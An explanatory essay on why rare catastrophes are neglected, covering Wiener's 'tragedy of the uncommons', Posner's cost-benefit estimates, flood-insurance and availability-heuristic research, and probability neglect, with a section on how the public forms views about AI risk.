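# Neglect of Rare Catastrophes and the Tragedy of the Uncommons

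## What the tragedy of the uncommons is

The tragedy of the uncommons is the misperception and mismanagement of catastrophic risks too rare for people to learn from experience. Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law and public policy at Duke University, named the problem. His examples include a large asteroid impact, a pandemic started by terrorists and a runaway accident in a physics laboratory. He holds that people and governments tend to give such dangers less attention or money than their probability and size justify, and he attributes this neglect partly to human psychology and partly to law and politics.

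The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gains from using more while all share the damage. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in a 1968 *Science* article. Suppose ten herders graze cattle on one pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all of its milk but bears only a tenth of the damage to the grass, so the herder gains by adding the cow even when the total damage is worth several times the milk. Every herder has the same incentive, and together they ruin the pasture.

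The phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" goes back to Wiener's (2005) review of two books in the *Book Reviews* section of the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. One was *Collapse*, in which the biologist Jared Diamond described societies that depleted their forests and other resources. Wiener replied that many societies avoid this fate. As a resource runs out, there are signs of scarcity, such as rising prices, and markets and governments can respond with monitoring, penalties, taxes or tradeable quotas. He cited the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. He did not think such responses were automatic, and he considered goods without a price, such as biodiversity, and resources under corrupt or short-sighted governments to be still at risk of depletion.

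The other book was *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and one of the founders of the economic analysis of law. Posner concentrated on four dangers: asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism with an engineered pathogen, and a particle accelerator accident that creates a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert its surroundings until the Earth was a small dense ball. He defined catastrophe so strictly that the influenza of 1918, which killed 20 to 40 million people, did not qualify. Wiener saw that the usual remedy for a commons problem might fail here, because the harm may come in one sudden event, with no gradual worsening to notice beforehand and little or no chance to respond.

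He developed the idea over the next fifteen years. In a talk included in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he added that uncommons risks become more prominent as societies solve their commons problems. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a set of slides for an OECD conference in Paris, listed the causes of neglect and some candidate risks, including global financial collapse and microbes brought back from space. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, an article in the journal *Global Policy*, set out the uncommons as a distinct type of problem. Financial collapse fits this type poorly, since governments lived through the crisis of 2008 and wrote new rules afterwards. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, narrowed the category by arguing that governments can meet local or regional catastrophes with a mix of prevention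 and learning, but that learning is itself a risky strategy against events that might end civilisation or all life.

The word "rare" is ambiguous. Wiener usually writes of risks that are both very improbable and outside anyone's experience, but a risk can be one without the other. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of an extinction-level catastrophe over the coming century. Such an event would be unprecedented, but at those odds it would not be very improbable. The distinction matters for AI. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so even someone who thinks one fairly likely can call it an uncommons risk. Posner set superintelligent machines aside in 2004 because he thought they were decades of scientific advance away from being a real threat, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review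 of his book. Wiener's 2010 list did not include AI either, though his curriculum vitae (2026) records a 2024 talk on what climate policy can teach about existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

### Sources of neglect

Wiener's explanation has three main parts, which *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (Wiener and Hamilton, 2025) restated almost unchanged. He calls the first unavailability. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. They can easily recall a recent flood, but they have no such example for an event that nobody remembers, and there is no crisis to push that event onto the political agenda.

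Disaster films complicate this account, because they have featured asteroids and plagues often enough that most people can picture them easily. Fischhoff (2005) noted this in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, another review of Posner's book, and read Posner as saying that people can envision the events but struggle with the probabilities. Wiener (2005) thought Hollywood makes such disasters look silly. Posner made a similar point in a talk described in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, speaking of an "imagination cost": some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously". If Wiener and Posner are right, an image from fiction does not make people take a hazard seriously the way a remembered event does, and may even make them take it less seriously.

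Mass numbing is the weakening of concern, per victim or in total, as the number of victims grows. Wiener took the idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic. His slides compare it with other ways concern might change with the death toll. Concern could rise in proportion to deaths, or faster if people give extra weight to catastrophes. It could also rise more slowly, so that the millionth death adds less than the tenth. Under mass numbing, the size of the toll itself dulls the response, so the largest disasters would receive the least concern for each life at stake.

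Underdeterrence is a problem of incentives, so even a manager who understood the risk perfectly could spend too little on preventing it. Courts discourage carelessness by making those responsible pay afterwards. That threat loses its force when a firm expects the government to bail it out, when the damage would exceed what the firm owns, or when the disaster would destroy the courts along with the defendant.

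In 2010 Wiener also listed short-termism, arguing that precautions bring few financial or political rewards soon enough to matter to those who must pay for them. In *The Japanese Catastrophe*, a blog post on the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Posner (2011) gave the example of a politician with a five-year horizon facing a disaster with a 1 percent chance each year. There is about a 95 percent chance that the politician will have left office, or at least stopped caring, before it strikes. Short-termism is not among the three causes that Wiener singled out in 2016. It is also less specific to rare catastrophes, since it would lead a government to neglect bridges and pensions too.

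These causes lead Wiener to expect experts to be more worried than the public about extreme risks of very low probability. Research on risk has often found the public more worried than experts about unusual but vivid dangers, such as terrorism or nuclear accidents. His slides show both patterns on a schematic graph of concern against probability. The public's curve is above the experts' for unusual events that people can easily call to mind, but falls below it for the rarest extreme risks, because people have no such event to remember.

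The graph includes no survey figures, and there are reasonable grounds to expect a different pattern. Wiener acknowledged in 2005 that Slovic, Elke Weber and others had found that people overstate rare and dreaded risks. More precisely, Parson wrote that people tend to ignore probabilities below some threshold, unless the danger is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, in which case they tend to overestimate it. Human extinction could well be all three. Polling is therefore needed to learn whether unfamiliarity calms people or frightens them, and the answer may differ from one risk to another.

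### Expected loss and the price of a life

Whether a society neglects a danger depends on how much attention the danger deserves. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Posner imagined an earthquake that would cost Japan $100 billion and had a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so precautions that cost more than that each year would not pay for themselves. Posner wrote that doing nothing may be the best course when the expected loss is small and prevention is expensive.

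The cost of protection and the expected cost of a catastrophe must cover the same period. For moving people away from coasts, Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, compares the annual cost of protection with the annual expected cost of tsunamis, not the whole cost of one. *Coping with catastrophic risks*, a Project Syndicate column published a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, counts a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century as 2,500 deaths a year. Warning sirens and lessons in recognising a tsunami cost little compared with that toll.

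To estimate the loss from human extinction, Posner counted the 6 billion people then alive and arbitrarily added another 6 billion for future generations. He valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. For the accelerator accident, he assumed a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, which lies between the figures that two teams of physicists had given for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The expected loss is $600 trillion divided by 10 million, or $60 million a year.

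The price of $50,000 per life is very low compared with the figure of about $7 million that US regulators used at the time to assess health rules. At $7 million per life, the loss of 6 billion people comes to $42 quadrillion, even without counting future people, and the same 1 in 10 million chance has an expected cost of $4.2 billion a year. Wiener suggested that a global average might be around $1.5 million per life.

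| Lives counted | Value per life | Total loss | Expected loss at 1 in 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | $50,000 | $600 trillion | $60 million |
| 12 billion | $1.5 million | $18 quadrillion | $1.8 billion |
| 6 billion | $7 million | $42 quadrillion | $4.2 billion |
| 12 billion | $7 million | $84 quadrillion | $8.4 billion |

Nothing about the physics changes between these rows, yet the annual sum that would justify precautions varies by a factor of 140.

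Posner reached his low figure by assuming that people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. Under the standard method, if workers accept $5 less in wages to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, economists divide $5 by one in a million to get $5 million per life. When the risk falls to one in ten million, the payment should fall to 50 cents, which still gives $5 million per life. Posner instead cut the value per life about a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for this persuasive. For example, studies of wages and purchases do not cover such small risks, but the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, and a lack of evidence does not justify a lower value.

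The cut also has the strange result that a smaller catastrophe can cost more than human extinction. For an asteroid two kilometres across, which has a greater than one-in-a-million chance of striking in a given year, Posner valued each life at $2 million. The deaths of 1.5 billion people then cost $3 quadrillion, five times as much as the death of everyone.

In Posner's defence, he meant $50,000 as a floor. If precautions are worth their cost at that value, they are worth it at any higher one, and both Wiener and Parson accepted this point. The probability is a harder problem. Physicists' upper limits for the Brookhaven collider ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year, depending on their assumptions, so even with the total loss fixed at $600 trillion, the expected loss could be anywhere from $12 billion to $1,200 a year. By Parson's account, Posner's middle figure turned the collider's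 net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. With the limit calculated by physicists at the European laboratory CERN, 1 in 500 million, the cost of the risk over the machine's ten-year life falls to about $10 million, and the collider's benefits easily exceed its costs.

Some people would reject putting a price on human extinction by counting lives, because this leaves out what is special about losing everyone. Wiener had some sympathy with this objection. He wrote that the figures omit the value of humanity's existence as such, and he applied to them the economist Michael Toman's remark that attempts to price all of nature produce a "serious underestimate of infinity". He still thought cost-benefit analysis worth comparing with the alternatives. Posner's *Catastrophe* interested him because it used the method to call for more regulation, when analysts had often used it to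 attack regulation.

### Telling neglect from a low priority

A government may spend little or nothing on a danger because it failed to notice the danger, or because it considered the danger and judged it remote or the remedies useless.

Posner tried to separate them with what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. This method divides a government's annual spending on a risk by the loss the event would cause, which gives the probability that the spending implies. If experts think the true probability is much higher, spending is too low. According to the magazine Reason, he applied this to a bioterrorist attack killing 100 million Americans. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion and federal research spending at $2 billion a year, which implies a chance of 1 in 500,000. He asserted that the real chance was much higher but gave no figure.

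The asteroid case is firmer because astronomers can count asteroids and date craters. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner puts the loss from a ten-kilometre asteroid at $600 trillion, so that spending implies a probability of about 1 in 150 million a year, close to the scientific estimate of one impact every 50 to 100 million years. For a two-kilometre asteroid, the implied probability is 1 in 750 million, while the estimated probability is 1 in 250,000. The expected loss from the two-kilometre asteroid alone is $12 billion a year, about 3,000 times the spending.

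Even a gap that wide does not prove neglect, because the right amount to spend depends on what the money can buy. Let *E* be annual spending, *L* the loss and *P* the probability that remains after the spending. A sensible government wants the smallest total of *E* + *P* × *L*. Suppose that every 1 percent increase in spending lowers the probability by *a* percent. The total is then smallest when *E* = *a* × *P* × *L*. Spending should equal the remaining expected loss only if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.1, spending a tenth of that loss is enough, and if no measure has any effect, the right budget is zero. Parson made this criticism but still agreed with Posner about asteroids, where better telescopes were an obvious next purchase. The strongest evidence of neglect is a specific, unfunded precaution that would reduce expected loss by more than it costs.

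Fischhoff raised a more basic objection by asking how anyone can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. The objection is strongest for bioterrorism and accelerators, and much weaker for asteroids. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* partly answers it by arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much higher spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, without appealing to the distant future. That argument still requires probabilities, but a rough lower limit on them may be enough when the possible loss is in the quadrillions.

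People's reactions give other evidence, which does not depend on knowing the true risk. Someone who has weighed a danger should care more when its probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and more when it threatens a billion people instead of a thousand. If neither change makes any difference, the person has probably not weighed it. A shift in attention without new information about the risk also suggests that people have not weighed it. The Project Syndicate column mentions that the 2004 tsunami stirred new interest in defence against asteroids. An asteroid that hit an ocean would cause tsunamis, so people may have learned something about the damage, but they learned nothing about how often asteroids strike.

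Real decisions can still be hard to classify. Before the 1969 Apollo 11 mission, public health agencies and scientists pressed NASA to quarantine the returning astronauts in case they carried microbes from the Moon. NASA built the facilities. After splashdown, however, the sea was rough and the capsule was heating up, so the recovery team opened the hatch and let the air inside escape. Wiener and Hamilton interpret this as putting three known and celebrated people ahead of protecting everyone else from a small chance of catastrophe. That is a fair reading if NASA shared the view of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had said that even a 1 percent uncertainty about lunar organisms was too much. But if the team thought the chance was one in many millions, opening the hatch may have been reasonable. Deciding between these readings would require knowing whether the team considered the odds and, if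 so, what it thought they were.

### Cautions and the case for acting early

Wiener's 2005 review raised two problems with simply worrying more about rare catastrophes, and he has returned to them since. The lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more catastrophes one can imagine, and as the probability approaches zero, the number of scenarios approaches infinity. If the end of all life also counts as an infinite loss, every scenario becomes an infinitesimal chance of an infinite harm, and the scenarios cannot be ranked. Discarding those that seem unreal risks repeating the error of ignoring whatever is improbable. Wiener proposed asking whether each risk's expected loss, with some premium for risk aversion, justifies the cost of prevention. This helps only when someone can estimate the probability at least roughly.

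Preventing one catastrophe may also cause another. An attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A tax on greenhouse gases could hasten a switch to a new energy source with a small catastrophic risk of its own. Wiener thought it would be "ironic and mistaken" to overlook such side effects, since they are improbable and severe, like the original danger. He recommends comparing whole portfolios of risks and looking for measures that reduce several at once. A trade-off is not by itself a sufficient reason to reject a precaution.

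Within those limits, Wiener favours acting in advance, but his reason differs from the usual one. Supporters of precaution commonly argue that when harm is uncertain, a government should not wait for proof before it acts. But almost every new technology involves uncertainty, which is often a reason to proceed in steps. Wiener spent much of his 2020 essay defending such regulation, in which agencies monitor results, study near-misses and revise their rules every five or ten years. He thinks it works best where later evidence is likely to resolve the uncertainty.

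Wiener argues that people can't learn from experience how to prevent an extinction-level event, because it is too rare to provide lessons beforehand and too destructive for anyone to use them afterwards. He offers this inability to learn, rather than uncertainty, as the best case for precaution. The argument would hold even if scientists knew the probability exactly.

How strongly the tragedy of the uncommons applies depends on what people can learn from besides direct experience. Astronomers have never seen a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth, but they can study old craters and track the objects that might hit next. Wiener observed in 2005 that no such record exists for strangelets. The two teams that assessed the Brookhaven collider had to reason from the Moon's survival through billions of years of exposure to cosmic rays.

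## Flood insurance and the availability heuristic

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the availability heuristic, which lies behind the first of Wiener's three causes, and explored it in ten studies. People who use the heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than uncommon ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

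In one experiment, the two psychologists played recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Listeners who tried to recall the names wrote down an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

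Those lists were almost evenly split, so the experiment shows a consistent bias but not a large one. Another of their experiments gives a better idea of its size. People said the letter K was about twice as likely to begin an English word as to come third in it, presumably because words that begin with K are easier to think of. In a typical text, K is about twice as likely to come third, so they were wrong by a factor of about four. People make similar mistakes about dangers. Read the Sequences' *Availability*, an online essay, describes a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked about causes of death. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many.

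These questions all have countable answers, but there are no past cases of accidental nuclear war to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of such an event by trying to imagine a story that leads to it. If they can't think of a reasonable story, they consider the event impossible or very unlikely, and if they think of a compelling one, it seems probable. This part of the paper was speculation, supported by everyday examples such as worrying more about accidental nuclear war after watching a film about it. They also quoted Robert Kates, who had studied flood plains in 1962 and described the people there as "very much prisoners of their experience". The worst recent flood seemed to set a limit on the losses these people thought worth preparing for.

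### Insurance before and after a flood

Researchers can use flood insurance to test this idea on people spending their own money. Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so homeowners who want cover buy a separate policy through a federal programme and renew it every year. The price depends on the flood zone and does not go up after a flood. Homeowners can look up their zone on public maps, and most communities have flood records going back decades.

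Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used this programme to study how beliefs change. He obtained counts of all the policies in the country through a freedom of information request and matched them with floods that led the president to declare a disaster. His most precise data cover 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. Such floods were not very rare, as 92 percent of the counties had at least one in those 18 years and the median county had three. He compared the number of policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the year before the flood, adjusting for fixed differences between communities and for changes across each state from year to year. Because which communities flood in a particular year is largely a matter of chance after these adjustments, he could attribute the remaining change to the flood.

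Take-up was flat in the years before a flood. It was 8 percent higher in the year of the flood and 9 percent higher the year after, so a town with 100 policies before the flood would have had 109. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its old level. Take-up rose and fell in the same way when the same community flooded again. More expensive floods did not raise take-up by more.

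If people learned from the whole flood record, a new flood would change their estimate of the risk only slightly, and the change would fade slowly. Suppose a town has had 5 floods in 50 years, so a resident puts the yearly chance at 10 percent. One more flood makes 6 in 51 years, or just under 12 percent, and after five dry years the estimate is still almost 11 percent. If the resident instead gives each past year only 80 percent of the weight of the year after it, the new flood raises the estimate from 10 percent to 28 percent, and five dry years bring it back down to about 9 percent. Gallagher simulated both kinds of learning with real flood records from 1958 onwards. With equal weight on every year, he could not reproduce both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. The versions that fitted best always discounted older floods.

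In a blog post about the study, Gallagher (2014) contrasted floods with a cluster of cancer cases that all appeared within three years. Earlier research found that the housing market's response to the cluster was consistent with people using all the information. He concluded that homeowners have more trouble using information from many years ago, even when a detailed map summarises it.

Local television coverage of floods also seems to lead people to buy insurance. Television markets in the United States are large and often don't match the areas affected by a flood. The Minneapolis market, for example, stretches more than 400 miles from north to south. This let Gallagher compare dry communities that were in the same television market as a flooded one, close to it, or both. Stations broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods in years when part of their market had flooded.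 In dry communities that saw this coverage, take-up rose by about 3 percent, a third of the rise in flooded ones. Being close to the flood made little further difference, except just outside the flooded counties.

These viewers also seem to have paid little attention to how relevant the flood was to them. Take-up rose as much far from the flood as near it, and it rose no more when the flooded area included the county whose flood history was most like the viewers' own. People using the news to work out their own risk should respond more to a flood in a similar place, even if a distant flood could teach them something about floods in general. Gallagher found no sign that they did, so the rise in take-up looks more like a response to vivid pictures.

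He did not claim to have shown that availability was the cause. He had counts of policies but could not tell who bought, kept or dropped them, so take-up may fall because people who remember a flood move away. About 5.5 percent of a county's residents moved in each year on average, and a model in which newcomers know only about the floods since their arrival can reproduce the pattern without anyone forgetting a flood. Take-up fell quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, which supports this explanation, but counties with more newcomers did not respond significantly differently. Homeowners may also wrongly believe that old floods have no bearing on today's risk, or find looking up the history more trouble than it is worth. Moving and the effort of research could both explain why concern fades, but they less easily explain why people react equally to relevant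 and irrelevant floods.

The effect is also small compared with the number of uninsured homes. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States are uninsured. Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 exposed homes have policies. A 9 percent rise adds 27, which leaves 673 homes uninsured even while memories of the flood are fresh. Availability can therefore explain why take-up rises and falls, but it explains poorly why take-up is so low to begin with. Price may be part of the reason, because most homeowners pay 30 to 40 percent more than the expected damage. Some may also count on the federal loans and grants that follow a disaster declaration.

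### How much a lifetime can miss

Floods come often enough to remind people of them, but people may never experience a rarer event. If an event has probability *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a flood with a 1 percent annual chance, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is 0.99^30, or 74 percent.

| Chance each year | No event in 30 years | No event in 80 years |
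|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Over an 80-year lifetime, 92 percent of people would never experience an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. They also learn little from experience about how rare the event is, since a person with 80 quiet years could easily be facing yearly odds of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Professionals have the same problem. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, the psychologists Hertwig and Wulff consider a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 out of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give it 23,024 times to have a 99 percent chance of seeing one.

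People can make up for some of this by learning from others. If 100 towns each face an independent 1 percent annual risk of flooding, an average of one will flood each year, and people in the other 99 can learn about it from the news. Older residents can also tell younger ones about past floods, but the effect may not last. Hertwig and Wulff mention an analysis of nearly 1,300 settlements in which people moved to safer ground after a major flood but drifted back towards the river in the second generation.

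Neither remedy works for a catastrophe that affects the whole world at once, because we have no other planet to observe. In the special case of extinction, anyone who looks back over human history will find none, whether the annual risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion, because an extinction would have left nobody to look back.

### Described risks and experienced risks

Experiments on gambling suggest that direct experience and written information have opposite effects on how people treat rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press drew one random outcome from that button's gamble, and the students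 could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

One of the choices resembled buying insurance. A student could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who pressed the buttons. The pattern also held for rare gains, when students chose between a 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 points and a 25 percent chance of winning 3. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent chose the chance at 32 points, compared with 12 percent of those who pressed the buttons.

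The psychologists said the first group overweighted the rare outcome and the second underweighted it. They inferred these weights from the students' choices and did not ask how likely the students thought the outcomes were. A student could know that a loss had a 10 percent chance and still choose as if the chance were higher or lower.

The most obvious reason for the difference is that the button-pressers stopped early. They typically pressed only about 15 times, or around seven times per button. Someone who samples a 10 percent outcome seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing it, by the same formula as for floods. Across the six problems, 78 percent of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. Other researchers suggested that these unlucky samples might explain the whole result, as Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare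 Events in Experience Based Decisions*. If so, the students were responding sensibly to misleading evidence.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analyzed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials. But some of the gap remained even when the samples closely matched the true odds. The gap was about 20 percentage points when people chose between a gamble and a certain result, and much smaller, or almost absent, when they chose between two gambles. The first kind of choice is closer to buying protection, which means accepting a definite cost to avoid a possible larger one.

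These results are a problem for Wiener's account, because a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe is a description. If people give too much weight to rare events that are described to them, they should overreact to such warnings, but Wiener expects them to do too little.

Part of the answer may be that real warnings rarely resemble the ones in the laboratory. The students had no reason to doubt the odds the experimenters gave them, and they had nothing else to think about. A member of the public who hears a warning about strangelets has to decide whether to believe it, and may find it too weird, as Posner feared. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016), a law article on hazardous government research, gives much the same reason for doubting that politicians will control such dangers. Many warnings also give no probability for people to overweight.

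Most people also hear a warning after years in which nothing happened. According to Hertwig and Wulff, people often rely on their experience when it conflicts with a description. In experiments they cite, a warning had more influence at the beginning of a series of decisions than after a run of safe outcomes. They suggest that this may help explain why nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and cash offers to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen an eruption. This example is weak evidence on its own, because residents also have jobs, homes and families there.

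If this is right, the same danger could cause alarm or indifference, depending on what people had experienced before they heard about it. New parents who read about a vaccine's rare side effects may worry too much, while an experienced doctor may worry too little. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, because someone could explain any level of concern after the fact by saying that either the description or the experience had more influence. A fair test would have to measure both beforehand and predict whether people would worry too much or too little.

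### Where people get their ideas about AI risk

People have no AI catastrophe to remember, but they can recall films, news of smaller incidents and their own use of chatbots. Industry insiders may be prone to availability bias too. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) includes it among the distortions he sees in AI companies.

If Tversky and Kahneman are right, a film about machines taking over should make a takeover seem more likely, because it gives people a story to imagine. Posner and Wiener thought fiction might instead make a danger seem silly. Both could be true of different people or different films. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that having one compelling story in mind makes others harder to imagine. Someone who pictures an army of robots might therefore reject a warning about an AI system that does its damage through computer networks, because the robots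 seem implausible.

Reported AI incidents are real, which should make them easier to take seriously, but they could still mislead people in the way Kates described among residents of flood plains. If the worst incident people remember is a chatbot giving dangerous advice, they may prepare for more of that and treat it as the worst that can happen. News of incidents would then raise concern about AI but not about a catastrophe.

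Evidence on whether films and incidents change people's views of AI risk is thin, but evidence on the effect of hearing the arguments is somewhat better. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked 89 people at a Harvard event to estimate the probability of an AI existential catastrophe before and after it. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who were only a little familiar with the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates, and their average rose by 12 points.

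People with more and less familiarity had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the others. The rise could have occurred because describing a danger has the most influence on people who have heard little about it, or because the speakers made good arguments that were new to them. The study had no comparison group, and people who attend an event on existential risk may be unusually open to the idea. The study also did not show how long the change lasted. If concern about AI behaves like concern about floods, much of it could fade.

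Daily use of chatbots might lower concern, because each harmless conversation is like another button press with no bad outcome. Someone who uses a chatbot ten times a day has 3,650 conversations a year. If one conversation in 10 million led to a disaster, this person would have a 99.96 percent chance of seeing none that year. They could come to feel very safe despite learning almost nothing about a risk of that size.

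These conversations are also limited as evidence because most warnings about an AI catastrophe concern more capable systems, or systems that someone has given more power or a harmful purpose. Someone who gets help with emails for a year learns something about how today's chatbot handles ordinary requests, but much less about those cases.

The evidence leaves open whether people make this mistake. Chatbots also make errors, and frequent users may notice them. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers showed people warnings about AI risks while they used chatbots. Afterwards, participants thought the chatbots' answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. One said their trust was "still fairly high" but that they were more aware of when to check an answer. The study was about everyday reliability, so it doesn't show what people think about catastrophe.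 It does show that people can become more critical of particular answers without losing trust in chatbots overall. They might also grow comfortable with their own chatbot while becoming more worried about AI.

Surveys give some reason to doubt that using AI has a strong calming effect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier polling and reports that concern about AI's risks appears to have risen in the few public surveys that repeated the same questions over several years. But those surveys don't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of news, warnings and better technology, so daily use may have calmed some people while other influences worried them more. Researchers could test this by following people from before they start using chatbots, giving some a warning at the start and others the same warning a year later. If harmless experience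 weakens warnings about AI as it does in the laboratory, the later warning should have less effect.

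## Small probabilities in the laboratory and after the 2001 terrorist attacks

People can know how likely a danger is and still react to how bad it would be with little regard for its probability. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) named this tendency in *Probability Neglect*. He thought that fear and other strong emotions produce the worst cases, but he also cited evidence that calm people have trouble telling small probabilities apart.

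The availability heuristic can make people misjudge how likely something is, whereas people who neglect probability hardly consider the question. Sunstein admitted that the two are usually hard to separate outside the laboratory, since a frightening news story can both make a danger seem more likely and distract people from the odds. If people have heard the odds and ignored them, availability is a less likely explanation.

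Sunstein accepted that a risk of 1 in 1,000 troubles people more than a risk of 1 in 100,000, but he thought the difference is far smaller than it should be. When a small risk becomes ten times as large, people should be willing to pay about ten times as much for protection.

### Electric shocks and arsenic

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked one group of people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Another group answered the same question about a $20 penalty. Each person heard only one probability.

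| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the larger chance of the penalty as to avoid the smaller chance, but only 1.4 times as much for the shock.

People who heard that the shock was certain would pay a median of $19.86 to avoid it, so they disliked it about as much as losing $20. At that price, a 1 percent chance of a shock has an expected cost of 20 cents and a 99 percent chance has an expected cost of $19.66. Because they neglected probability, people offered 35 times what they should have to avoid the 1 percent chance and only about half of what they should have to avoid the 99 percent chance.

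The shocks were imaginary, and emotion may not be the only difference between the two columns. People know what $20 is worth but have to guess what a shock would feel like. Later researchers dealt with part of this problem by matching the outcomes for each person. Makani et al. (2024) describe a study in which Swiss students first said what they would pay to avoid a drug's side effects, such as memory loss. The researchers then used each student's prices to construct equivalent choices about money. According to Makani et al., laboratory studies of this kind have found that people decide less well when the outcomes stir emotion.

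Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) also predicted that people would find an emotionally attractive prize more appealing, relative to cash, when it was uncertain than when it was guaranteed. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with many groups of people. They found a very small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications. That test did not involve shocks, but both experiments rely on the same theory of emotion, so the failed replication is a reason for some caution about the shock result.

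Sunstein ran his own experiment on a decision the US government was facing at the time, about how much arsenic to allow in drinking water. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk. Some read that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. Half of each group read only that the risk was of cancer, and the rest read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, repeated the experiment with 67 Harvard law students.

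| Students | Description of the cancer | Mean payment, 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment, 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago | Vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard | Plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard | Vivid | $212 | $250 | 1.2 |

No group would pay anywhere near ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. The Chicago students' average payment roughly doubled. The vivid description seemed to weaken their response to the probability, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The effect was clearer at Harvard, where only the students who read the plain description would pay significantly more to remove the larger risk. Among those who read the vivid one, the median payment was $200 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger.

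The form the students filled in may have exaggerated the effect by raising their stated payments for the small risk and limiting those for the large one. They could tick only $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more. At the US regulators' figure of $7 million per life, removing a 1 in 1,000,000 risk is worth $7, which was not an option. If a typical student would pay $100 to remove that risk, a proportional payment for the larger one would be $1,000, which the form could record only as "$800 or more".

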